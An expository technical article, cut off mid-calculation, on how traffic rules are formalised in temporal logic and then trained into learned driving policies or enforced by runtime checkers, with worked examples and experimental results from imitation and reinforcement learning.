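# Training traffic rules into learned driving policies or enforcing them at runtime

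## What a learned driving policy is and how a traffic rule is written for a machine

A learned driving policy is a neural network trained on data to turn what a car senses into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. In older self-driving software, engineers wrote the driving logic by hand, so a speed limit could be a specific line of code. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it has no line of code that states the limit. To make a policy obey traffic law, developers can shape those weights during training or add a separate program that checks each planned movement before the car carries it out, and some do both.

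In *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Zhang, Kacem and colleagues trained a small policy network to cross an intersection that has no signs or lights. Every tenth of a second, the network receives 18 numbers. Three are the car's own speed, its distance to the goal and its distance to the area where paths cross. The other 15 are a speed, a distance and a yes-or-no value for priority for each of the five vehicles nearest to that area. The network outputs a command to drive at 5 m/s, creep at 1 m/s or brake to a stop. A conventional controller turns the command into throttle and brake.

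Planners have grown a great deal since. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, a simulated test of compliance with traffic signs, fine-tuned one with 37.2 million weights that takes in road users and signs as a list of objects and puts out a path, a series of waypoints and a target speed. Other policies start from raw camera images. In every case the output is only a proposal until something has checked it or the car has acted on it. A rule can act at two points:

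```
Before deployment:  recorded drives or simulation -> training -> network weights


^ a rule can act here

On the road:        sensors -> policy -> proposal -> runtime checker -> steering, brakes


^ a rule can act here
```

Trained-in compliance is rule-following that results from the policy's training, with nothing correcting it on the road. A runtime checker, also called a safety filter, shield or validation layer, is a separate program that can reject, alter or replace the policy's proposal. Each time it does so is called an intervention. The fallback is the manoeuvre the car carries out after the checker rejects a proposal, such as braking in its lane.

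### How a policy learns and how people test it

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded expert driving. The training program compares the path the network proposes with the path the driver took and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. Nobody has to state the traffic rules. For example, if the recorded drivers stopped at red lights, the network lowers its error by stopping at them too.

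In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error instead of copying recorded driving. A scoring function returns a reward for the policy's actions, and training shifts the weights towards actions that lead to more reward over the long run. Because trial and error includes crashes, developers usually train the policy in simulation, where a program computes how the car and other road users move. Zhang and colleagues coupled two simulators, using CARLA to compute the physics of the car in training and SUMO to move up to ten other vehicles, all of which obeyed the priority rule.

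Researchers test driving policies in open loop or closed loop. An open-loop test runs the policy on recorded data and measures how far its planned path is from the path the human drove. The recording continues unchanged whatever the policy plans. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change the situation it faces next, so a car that brakes late ends up past the stop line and has to continue from there.

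The usual open-loop score is a distance, so a plan that stops half a metre past the stop line can score as well as one that stops half a metre short of it. Smirnova and colleagues go further and hold that open-loop benchmarks cannot, by design, reveal rule violations. That is a little too strong, since anyone can check a planned path against a written rule without driving it, as a runtime checker does. Closed-loop tests can also miss violations, because they count only those for which someone has written a detector. Smirnova and colleagues wrote detectors for 34 signs and built scenes in which breaking the rule gives the policy an advantage. In some of these, the shorter of two roads to the destination is off limits.

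### From a legal sentence to a formula

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined", so a machine cannot compute them as written. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), explain that the rules are loose because courts have to be able to decide cases in which evidence is missing. To formalize a rule for German motorways, they first collect relevant material from the regulation, court decisions and lawyers. They then restate the rule in plain but exact language that a lawyer can still review, list the facts a computer has to establish, and join those facts into a formula.

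The stop sign shows how much the restating adds. The German text, in translation, amounts to one line: a driver must stop and give way. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), had to settle where the car must stop, for how long, and what counts as stopping. In their tests the car has to stand for at least 3 seconds with the stop line less than 1 metre ahead, and "standing" means a speed within 0.1 m/s of zero, to allow for measurement error. The line of law contains none of these numbers, and the paper lists them as user-defined parameters. With slightly shortened names for the facts, the rule reads:

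$$G\big(\text{passing line} \wedge \text{stop sign} \wedge \neg\,\text{traffic light} \Rightarrow O(G_{[0,\,3\,\mathrm{s}]}(\text{line ahead} \wedge \text{standing}))\big)$$

Whenever the car passes the stop line at a stop sign and no working traffic light governs the intersection, it must at some earlier time have stood just before the line for 3 continuous seconds.

The capital letters are operators of temporal logic, a notation for statements whose truth depends on time. $G$ means "always", $O$ means "at least once before now", and $F$, which other rules use, means "at some point from now on". A subscript limits an operator to a span of time. The remaining symbols are the ordinary logical ones for "and", "not" and "if-then". Temporal logics differ in which rules they can express. Linear temporal logic, which Esterle and colleagues used, can put events in order but cannot state a duration,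 as *TR2MTL* (2024) notes, so it can express "stop before entering" but not "stop for 3 seconds". Metric temporal logic adds time spans. Signal temporal logic also has them and works directly on measured quantities such as speed and distance.

To obey a red light, the computer must know the colour of the signal that governs the direction in which the car is turning. In the intersection paper by Maierhofer and colleagues, the car must stop at a yellow light only if it could have done so without braking harder than 4 m/s². For right of way, each approach gets a priority number based on its signs: 1 for a stop sign, 2 for a yield sign, 3 for no sign, and 4 or 5 on a priority road. The vehicle with the lower number may enter only if it does not endanger the other. It endangers the other if that vehicle's driver, within 15 metres, has to brake at 1 m/s² or more, or if the two vehicles occupy the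 shared stretch of road less than a second apart (half a second if the other vehicle goes first).

The law does not require those figures. Zhang and colleagues also formalised the German rule that traffic from the right goes first at an unmarked intersection. They counted a violation whenever their car was inside the intersection while a vehicle with priority was within 30 metres of it or at most 3 seconds away. Suppose such a vehicle is 25 metres away and approaching at a steady 5 m/s. It will arrive in 5 seconds, and the policy's car gets across in 3. This crossing is a violation under Zhang and colleagues' version, because the other vehicle is within 30 metres, but legal under Maierhofer and colleagues' version, because nobody had to brake and two seconds separated the cars.

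### Robustness and the speed-limit example

A formula of this kind is either true or false. Signal temporal logic can also give a number, called the robustness, which is positive if a path satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026) defines the size of this number as the distance from the boundary between satisfying the rule and breaking it. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) gives the standard way to calculate it. The robustness of a simple comparison is the quantity minus the threshold. "And" takes the lower of two robustness values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over the time span, and "eventually" takes the largest.

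Take a road with a limit of 50 km/h and a proposal with planned speeds of 46, 49 and 52 km/h at three successive moments. The rule is "always, speed at or below the limit", so the robustness is the smallest value of limit minus speed:

$$\rho = \min(50-46,\ 50-49,\ 50-52) = \min(4,\ 1,\ -2) = -2$$

The plan breaks the rule by 2 km/h, and the two legal moments do not offset the third. The motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues contain the same formula and specify that the lowest limit applies when the car straddles lanes with different limits.

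In training by imitation, a developer can turn the −2 into a rule-derived loss, a term in the training objective that is zero for a legal plan and grows with the breach. Here $\max(0, -\rho)$ gives 2. To shrink it, the training program has to trace the number back through the formula to the planned speeds, and from there into the weights. This is backpropagation, the ordinary way of training a network, and Leung and colleagues wrote software that carries it through any formula of signal temporal logic. The minimum causes some trouble, because it passes a correction only to the worst moment and, as *GradSTL* (2025) points out, it is not differentiable everywhere. The usual remedy is a smoothed minimum. A common version is

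$$-\gamma \log \sum_i e^{-x_i/\gamma}$$

where the $x_i$ are the three differences. With $\gamma = 1$ it gives −2.05 instead of −2, and it sends about 95% of the correction to the 52 and nearly all of the rest to the 49.

In reinforcement learning, robustness can serve as the reward. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives a simple example in which a robot's path that enters a forbidden region has a robustness of −0.05 and receives a negative reward, while a path that meets the specification has a robustness of 0.1. Huang, Mair and colleagues used robustness as a reward with German motorway rules in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

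On the road, a runtime checker can compute the same −2 and reject the plan because the value is negative. Huang and colleagues consider a speed limit too easy to need learning, because a planner can penalise or filter out paths that exceed it. They kept learning for breaches that become unavoidable before a short-sighted planner notices them. Their example is a car halfway past a long truck when a no-overtaking sign appears, with no room left to return to the right-hand lane.

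Scoring a plan by its smallest value over time is a choice that affects how plans rank. A second plan at a constant 51 km/h has a robustness of −1 and so ranks above the first, although it is over the limit the whole way. If the excess is added up instead, the second plan ranks below the first, with a total of 3 against 2. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a driving benchmark with 19 formalised objectives, shows that the same choice can change which path ranks higher on the clearance a car keeps from other vehicles. It also adds a distance term to its measure for staying on the road, because the part of the car's area outside the road stops growing once the whole car has left it.

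### Obeying the law and avoiding collisions

The robustness value for a speed limit doesn't measure whether the car hits anything. If the limit is 50 km/h, a plan that drives into the back of a stopped lorry at 46 km/h has a robustness of +4. Reaching 52 km/h on an empty road breaks the law but harms nobody.

Smirnova and colleagues measured both kinds of mismatch. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for completing its route, reached its destination in 73.7% of their test episodes and collided in 21.0%. It reached the destination and also obeyed the sign in only 2.9%. In at least 49.8% of episodes, therefore, it reached the destination without a collision but broke the rule. CaRL had no explicit access to the traffic rules, so this result reflects what training for progress leaves out, rather than a policy overriding a sign it had recognised. The planner they fine-tuned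 on rule-abiding drives showed the opposite mismatch. On one routing sign, number 4.1.4 in the Russian code, it complied in 100% of episodes but collided in 37.5%. All of these results come from simulation, and the fine-tuned planner received the identity of each sign as data, so vision errors did not affect its results.

Zhang and colleagues treated avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules as separate aims. Their policy lost 15 points of reward for a collision at 5 m/s and 5 points for a breach of the right of way. Their runtime checker brakes the car when it comes dangerously close to another vehicle, using the formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published model of safe distances, while a separate monitor tracks the right-of-way rule. Maierhofer and colleagues observe that the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules have no legal basis because they were not derived from national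 law. A car with such a checker may keep a safe distance and still drive through a stop sign. The two aims can also conflict. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved almost into the oncoming side of the road to avoid a fallen scooter rider. A rule set needs an order of priority for such cases.

### Who chooses the facts and thresholds

A rule-derived loss, a rule-based reward and a runtime checker all require someone to choose the facts the rule uses, decide how the car establishes them and set the thresholds. A mistake in any of these steps affects the rule both in training and at runtime. If the map gives a limit of 60 where the posted limit is 50, the example plan has a robustness of +8 and will pass in both cases.

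A policy that learns the rules only from demonstrations needs none of this, but it adopts the thresholds of the drivers it learned from. When Maierhofer and colleagues ran their intersection formulas over recorded German traffic, about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop rule. That figure overstates how well drivers obeyed stop signs, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed one. Those that broke the rule mostly rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line, and a policy that copied these drivers exactly would do the same. On the motorway, Maierhofer and colleagues found that just under 78% of vehicles stayed within the speed limits in their rule, which include 80 km/h for trucks, about 63% kept a safe distance, and about 37% complied with every rule tested.

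## Learning the rules from demonstrations and added loss terms

The imitation loss measures how far a policy's proposal is from what the recorded driver did in the same scene. In its simplest form it adds up squared distances:

$$L_{\text{imit}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the policy's planned position at time $t$, and $p_t$ is the driver's actual position. Training lowers the average of this number over all recorded scenes.

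Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a planner at the self-driving company Waymo with a more detailed loss, which compares position, heading, speed and the area the car covers. Their network receives top-down pictures of the surroundings that show stop signs, speed limits and the state of the traffic lights. It plans ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart. The recordings came to about 26 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. In simulation, the version that learned purely by imitation already coped well with stop signs and red lights, in 20 scenarios of each. For their final version, the researchers also ran 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign in the picture. The car behaved correctly every time, so it was reacting to the sign and not to the general look of an intersection. (Twenty successes out of 20 are still compatible with a failure rate of up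 to 14%, at 95% confidence.)

Copying works here because a stop sign is a good predictor of where recorded drivers slow down, so the network lowers its loss by using it. But a driver who is about to stop is usually slowing already, so a network that sees the car's past motion may instead learn to continue the slowing and ignore the sign. When such a network drives by itself, nothing starts the slowing, and the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues dealt with this by hiding the past positions in half of the training examples.

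The network also has to perceive the cue. UniAD, a driving network that works from camera images, detects traffic lights reliably but doesn't distinguish their colours, because its training labels didn't include colour. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a small training task in which the network predicts the colour and whether a light or stop sign applies to its own car. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) has a similar task for red lights and another for the distance and angle of the nearest stop line. These extra losses teach the network to recognise the cues a rule depends on, but they don't penalise a path that crosses the stop line.

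### Rolling stops and the choice of demonstrations

A policy that imitates drivers also picks up their violations. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives an example with a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. After learning from expert demonstrations, the model complied with the UK Highway Code's safe-speed rule in 100% of cases in clear weather, on wet roads and on bends, and in 98.4% in poor visibility, but in only 43.6% on icy roads. The paper attributes this to the demonstrations, which did not always follow the rules.

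The best-known example is the rolling stop, in which a driver slows down at a stop sign without fully stopping. Tesla's recall of 53,822 cars in early 2022, which people often connect with this example, is poor evidence of a copied habit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes the rolling stop as a deliberate feature of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta software, introduced in October 2020. The car would pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) only if the driver had switched the feature on, visibility was good, every road into the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes connected with the feature and disabled it with a software update. Fortune (2023) reported that a recall of 362,758 Tesla vehicles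 a year later again cited incomplete stops as an example of unsafe behaviour at intersections.

Version 12 of Tesla's FSD software, which Elon Musk demonstrated in a livestream in August 2023, raises the question of whether a learned policy copies human drivers' habits. Musk said that this version learned from video of human drivers and had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes the car slowing at one stop sign without halting and driving over the painted marker. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk first said 5% and was corrected, but it defines the 0.5% as the share of drivers who come to a complete stop at all stop signs. That definition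 would exclude a driver who stops fully nine times out of ten, so the two versions of the claim differ greatly. In either version, the figure comes from a livestream remark, not a published measurement.

If the first reading is right, 5 out of 1,000 recorded passes show a full stop. Suppose the car's lowest speed is 2 m/s in the other 995, and nothing in the scene distinguishes the two groups. A network that minimises squared error will plan the mean, a lowest speed of 1.99 m/s. One that minimises absolute error, which Bansal and colleagues used for speed, will plan the median, 2 m/s. The five full stops therefore have little or no effect on the plan. Adding more recordings with the same mix doesn't change this, but training only on those five gives a lowest speed of zero.

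Such selection is the obvious remedy, and Tesla did select its recordings in a general way. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from a book about Musk in which a Tesla engineer says that the company used data only from people who had handled a situation well. Human labellers graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", which does not necessarily include a full stop. Kothari reports Musk as saying that Tesla had "artificially trained" the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Neither Kothari nor Notebookcheck explains how, so Tesla may have searched its recordings for the rare full stops, staged new ones or done something else.

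The selection of training data can also make a system less likely to obey traffic law. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla employees who labelled video. Some said they were told to ignore signs forbidding a U-turn or a right turn on red. If these allegations by unnamed workers are accurate, the labels would have lacked the information the system needed to obey those signs.

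Training on demonstrations chosen for compliance can have a large effect. For example, after Smirnova and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on rule-abiding drives, it reached the destination while obeying the sign 90.8% of the time for rules about obstacles, up from 3.7%.

### Adding a rule to the loss

A developer who can't find enough lawful recordings can write the rule into the training objective. The total loss is then

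$$L = L_{\text{imit}} + w \cdot \max(0,\ m - \rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the robustness of the proposal, $m$ is a safety margin and $w$ is the weight of the rule. Leung and colleagues use this form of penalty. It falls to zero once the robustness reaches the margin, so a plan gains nothing by being more cautious than that.

The plan from the previous section has speeds of 46, 49 and 52 km/h on a road with a limit of 50, so its robustness is −2. With a margin of 1 km/h the penalty is $\max(0,\ 1+2) = 3$, and with $w = 1$ the total loss is the imitation loss plus 3. If the recorded driver drove at exactly these speeds, the imitation loss and its gradient are both zero, so the gradient of the total loss comes only from the rule penalty.

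To find the update direction, the training program works out how the penalty changes with each planned speed. With the smoothed minimum from the previous section and $\gamma = 1$, the derivatives are 0.002, 0.047 and 0.950. The update goes the opposite way, so a step of size 1 gives

$$(46,\ 49,\ 52) - (0.002,\ 0.047,\ 0.950) = (45.998,\ 48.953,\ 51.050)$$

The plain minimum would give almost the same step here, $(0, 0, -1)$, because one moment is much worse than the others.

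The smoothed minimum helps when several moments break the rule by similar amounts. For a plan of 52, 52.1 and 52 km/h, the plain minimum corrects only the middle speed. A step of size 1 lowers it to 51.1, but the other two stay at 52, so the robustness improves only from −2.1 to −2. The smoothed minimum splits the same step into 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, which raises the robustness to about −1.74. In a plan with fifty moments, the plain minimum would spend many updates lowering one peak at a time.

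Rules with nested operators make this worse. The stop-sign rule requires the car to stand still for 3 seconds at some point. For the standing part of that rule, robustness is computed by taking the minimum within each 3-second period and then the maximum of those minimums. If the car rolls through, the correction is exactly zero for every planned speed except the highest one in the slowest period. Leung and colleagues warn that such zeros can cause numerical difficulties in training.

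Smoothed robustness no longer changes sign exactly at the legal limit. A plan at a constant 49 km/h is legal, yet the formula above gives it a robustness of −0.10. Leung and colleagues also offer a weighted average that favours the worst moments, but it gives a plan of 46, 46 and 50.1 km/h a score of +0.03 even though the plan breaks the limit. A margin covers small errors of this kind, and developers can sharpen the approximation as training goes on. A third option in the same paper replaces the minimum with a weighted sum over time, which gives smoother paths. With equal weights, it would score the 46, 49 and 52 plan at an average of +1 and fail to penalise the breach.

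After the first update the imitation loss starts to pull back, since the plan no longer matches the driver. With the plain minimum, and if the network can set the third speed freely, the two forces balance at

$$v_3 = 52 - \frac{w}{2}$$

until the plan reaches the margin. A weight of 1 therefore leaves the car at 51.5 km/h however long training continues. It takes a weight of 4 to reach the limit and 6 to reach the full margin. If the driver had been going at 60, the weight would have to be 20 just to reach the limit. A rule-derived loss of this kind works as a price on violations, and the network pays it wherever the demonstrations pull harder. Leung and colleagues state plainly that the added term does not guarantee compliance.

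### What added losses changed in experiments

Leung and colleagues tried the method on small problems. In one, a network had to fit noisy data that broke a rule requiring the signal to stay between 0.48 and 0.52 for a certain time. A network trained only to fit the data also broke the rule, but one trained with an added rule-derived loss of weight 2 followed it much more closely. In another, the network saw only short recordings, but the researchers let it predict further ahead and applied the rule to the longer prediction. It learned to end up in the required range, although no recording went that far. These examples show that the gradient can train a network to follow a rule more closely, but they involve no road traffic and give no violation rates. Later software for the same calculation includes *STLCG++* (2025) and *GradSTL*.

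Results for perception are more concrete. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe a sign-recognition network whose loss includes logical rules about shape and colour. It clearly beat ordinary networks on images manipulated to fool them and did about as well on normal ones. Another logic-based loss improved detection accuracy by up to 3.95% when only a fifth of the data had labels. Recognising signs better helps a car obey them, but planning a lawful path is a separate problem.

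ChauffeurNet remains the most instructive test with an actual driving policy. Bansal and colleagues did not use temporal logic. They wrote penalties directly on the picture from which the network plans. The one for leaving the road is

$$L_{\text{road}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,\big(1-\text{Road}(x,y)\big)$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the picture's width and height, $B$ is the predicted likelihood that the car will cover a given pixel, and Road is 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere. The collision loss has the same form, with the pixels of other road users in place of those off the road.

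The recordings contained no collisions, so a network that had learned to stay close to the human path would hardly ever trigger these penalties. The researchers therefore created bad situations artificially. They shifted the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point that led back to the original path. Some of these curves ran into other cars or off the road, which triggered the penalties.

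They then compared five versions in closed-loop simulation, with 20 scenarios per test:

| Training | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Collides in about half, sometimes gets stuck | Never recovers |
| With perturbed paths | Collides in about half | Recovers in half |
| With perturbed paths and added losses | Collides in about half | Recovers in half |
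| Same, imitation at half weight | Collides in about half | Always recovers |
| Same, imitation switched off for a random half of examples | Collides in 10% | Always recovers |

Adding the losses at full imitation weight made no visible difference in either test. Results improved only when imitation had less weight, which fits the balance of forces in the speed-limit example. Behind a slow car, though, the last version did worse than the one with half-weight imitation. It twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the left edge of the road. With 20 scenarios per test, small differences mean little. Since all five versions already handled stop signs and red lights, the experiment can't show whether added losses improve compliance with either.

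Researchers have kept adding loss terms to planners since 2018, though often in a different form. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) adds three terms to its path loss. Two of them train the network to predict whether each planned point is on the road and on the route, and whether it would lead to a collision. If the network correctly labels a point on the pavement as off the road, the road term adds almost nothing to the loss, whereas Bansal and colleagues' version would penalise the point. The prediction helps only if another part of the system uses it to choose a better path.

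There is still a trade-off between compliance and other aims. In *DriveZero* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning, a reward for obeying red lights cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six overall driving scores fell. Those scores do not count red-light violations, so a developer who used them to tune the reward's weight would lower it.

### Rare scenes and the policy's own mistakes

A rule-derived loss needs no example of correct behaviour, but it does need a scene in which the rule applies. If the training set contains no temporary speed limits, the loss never corrects a plan that ignores one. Perturbing the data can extend the set. Bansal and colleagues could move the car and redraw their top-down pictures, but they note that this would be difficult with raw camera images, which would have to show the street from a position the camera never occupied. Moving the car also adds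 no new signs or road layouts, and developers have to anticipate the mistakes to simulate.

Even when the scene is in the training set, the average can hide it. Imagine 10,000 scenes, of which 10 contain a temporary limit at roadworks. The policy ignores that limit and drives 20 km/h too fast, but is legal everywhere else. With no margin and a weight of 1, the average penalty is

$$\frac{10 \times 20}{10{,}000} = 0.02$$

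A policy that exceeded the limit by 0.02 km/h in every scene would have the same average, and nobody would notice the excess on the road. Worse, if ignoring the roadworks reduces the network's average imitation loss by 0.03 elsewhere, the total loss falls and training reinforces the violation.

The usual solution is to give rare scenes more weight in training. If each roadworks scene counts 100 times, the weighted average penalty rises from 0.02 to about 1.8, which outweighs the benefit of the violation. *RedLight-VLA* reweights its training samples in a similar way, and adds the traffic-light and stop-line tasks because reweighting alone doesn't teach a network what a red light is. Reweighting also requires knowing which scenes need more weight, and it can't help with scenes that are missing from the data. Too much weight on unusual examples can also distort ordinary driving. Bansal and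 colleagues gave their perturbed examples only a tenth of the normal weight so that the network would not learn to reproduce the perturbations.

Even with a rule-derived loss, each training scene in recorded data starts where a human driver had brought the car, at the speed the human had chosen. If the policy brakes slightly late, it may reach the last 10 metres before a stop line faster than any recorded driver did. The imitation loss has no example of this situation, and the rule-derived loss was never applied to it, because in training the policy always started those 10 metres at a human driver's speed. A small error can therefore put the policy in an unfamiliar situation, where its next error is likely to be larger.

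Open-loop scores can favor the worse driving policy. On 10,000 recorded examples, Bansal and colleagues' imitation-only version stayed closer to the human path than their final version, but in closed loop it drove much worse and never recovered from a shift.

Closed-loop training addresses this by having the policy drive in a simulator and applying the losses or rewards to the situations it gets into. An expert can demonstrate what to do in those situations, but has to do so again for every new round of mistakes. Reinforcement learning needs a reward instead of an expert. Bansal and colleagues avoided both methods and relied on perturbed recordings, but they concluded that rare and highly interactive situations would probably need exploration in simulation. A reward can also help when the demonstrations themselves are at fault, as they were on the icy roads. In *Competent Autonomous Driving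 Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models*, reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward raised compliance there from 43.6% to 100%.

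## Reinforcement learning with penalties for breaking the rules

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's weights to increase the total reward the policy collects in a simulated trip. If the reward depends only on progress, the policy learns to run red lights, because waiting delays the reward for arriving. Developers therefore assign a penalty to each collision or rule violation. They can subtract the penalties from the reward or train the policy to keep their total under a limit.

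Subtracting is simpler. If $R$ is the return from progress and $C$ is the number of violations in an episode, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over episodes and $\lambda$ is a fixed price per violation. Zhang and colleagues did this when they took off 5 points for a breach of the right of way. Suppose that running a certain red light raises the return by 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the best policy runs it, and with $\lambda = 0.4$ it stops. A price of 40 leads to the same behaviour at that light as 0.4, but it can teach an inexperienced policy to stay parked, since a car that doesn't move breaks few rules. The developer has to find a suitable price by trial and error.

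Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the price with a limit $d$ on the average number of violations:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$$

The standard method still uses a price, now called a multiplier, but adjusts it during training. It turns the problem into

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d)$$

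The training program improves the policy at the current price, measures the average number of violations $\hat{C}$ in the latest episodes, and then updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big)$$

The penalty weight rises while the policy breaks the rule more often than the limit allows and falls when it breaks the rule less often. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes, and the maximum keeps it from going negative, because a negative weight would reward violations.

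For example, let every episode contain one red light, and let the gain from running it vary evenly between 0 and 1 depending on how long the car would have to wait. The best policy runs the light whenever the gain exceeds $\lambda$, so it breaks the rule in a share $1-\lambda$ of episodes. With a limit of 0.01, a step size of 0.5 and a policy that adapts fully after each update, training goes like this:

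| Updates so far | Price $\lambda$ | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.743 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 0.866 | 0.134 |
| Many | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the end the car runs only the 1% of lights at which waiting would cost it the most.

### What a limit on the average permits

A limit of one violation per 100 episodes may sound as if the car will obey the rule 99% of the time wherever it drives, but the constraint doesn't require that. Suppose that 1% of episodes contain a level crossing, and that the policy always ignores the signal there and obeys every signal elsewhere. Its average is

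$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

The policy meets the limit exactly, so $\hat{C} - d$ is zero and the update leaves the penalty weight unchanged. Training may even favour using the permitted violations at level crossings, where waits can be long and skipping them can gain the most reward.

A developer can give level crossings their own limit and their own multiplier. A policy that ignores every crossing signal then has a violation rate of 1 against a limit of 0.01, and the multiplier rises until the policy stops ignoring them. This requires a list of scenario types, and the same problem can recur within a type, for example if the car ignores the signal only at night. A limit of zero formally permits no violations, but $\hat{C} - d$ is then never negative, so the multiplier can never fall, and it rises each time the policy breaks a rule while trying random actions.

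The program also has to measure the violation rate. If it runs 1,000 episodes per update, a policy exactly at the limit of one in 100 will have 10 violations on average, and counts from 4 to 17 would be common. With a limit of one in a million, nearly all 1,000-episode updates would have no violations, whether the policy met the limit or exceeded it tenfold.

### Robustness as a reward on German motorways

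A penalty that counts violations is the same for driving 1 km/h over the limit as for 50 km/h over, while one based on robustness, the margin by which a rule is met or broken, grows with the excess speed. But the return adds up rewards over time, so periods of legal driving can offset a violation, as they did with the weighted sum in the previous section. Counting only negative margins prevents this.

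Huang and colleagues used robustness as the reward for three motorway rules. The car must keep a safe distance, must not drive faster than vehicles in the lanes to its left unless they are in slow or queueing traffic, and must be in the right-hand lane when it passes a no-overtaking sign. They trained each rule in a separate phase of 20,000 steps and combined the robustness reward with a reward for progress. Without the progress reward, positions near the destination looked worse than distant ones because fewer steps remained in which to collect reward. If each legal step earns one point, a position 50 steps from the end is worth 50 points and a position 5 steps from the end is worth only 5.

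The trained network estimates the future reward from a given position, and a conventional planner uses that estimate, so the network is not strictly a learned driving policy. Every half second, the planner generates possible paths for the next 2 seconds, discards those that are physically impossible or lead to a collision, and chooses among the rest using a cost function that includes the network's estimate. That estimate also covers violations beyond those 2 seconds.

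The experiments used 100 drone recordings of German motorway traffic, with a no-overtaking sign added to each. In a test with the sign at 300 metres, a baseline that computed only the current robustness began to score the left lane lower at about 250 metres. The trained network began at about 230 metres, which gives a car travelling at 90 km/h an extra 0.8 seconds. It also lowered its scores for the left lane earlier than for the right, which makes sense because a car on the left needs time to change lanes. Some of the network's lead over the baseline may come from better information rather than learned foresight, since it received the distance to the sign from 100 metres away and the baseline detected the sign only from 50. For the rule about traffic on the left, the estimates remained unstable. The paper reports heat maps and training curves but no violation rates, so it doesn't establish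 how many violations the method prevents.

### Gigaflow and driving learned by self-play

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without human driving data. In self-play, copies of the policy control all the moving road users, and the policy learns from all their experience. Nobody has to program the other drivers, and they become more skilled as the policy does.

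Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000. The worlds were stretched and mirrored versions of eight synthetic maps with a total of 136 km of road. Road users had to travel from random starting points to random destinations. The network received the positions of lanes, road edges, stop lines and nearby road users as data, not as camera images.

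The policy earned one point for each waypoint or destination it reached, with penalties for collisions, leaving the road, harsh driving and crossing a stop line at red. At the start of each episode, the program drew a separate set of penalties for every road user. The basic collision penalty ranged from 0 to 3 and the red-light penalty from 0 to 1. The network received these values as inputs, so it learned to drive both like someone who never runs a red light and like someone who often does. The developer sets the values after training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues confirm that a lower red-light value makes the policy more willing to run lights, so anyone operating the policy can change how it complies with that rule without retraining it.

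Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also limited red lights in training to 10 seconds. Their training discounts future rewards by 0.1% for every step of 0.3 seconds, so waiting has a price. Take a car with four points still to collect right after the light. Waiting 10 seconds, or about 33 steps, costs it

$$4 \times (1 - 0.999^{33}) \approx 0.13$$

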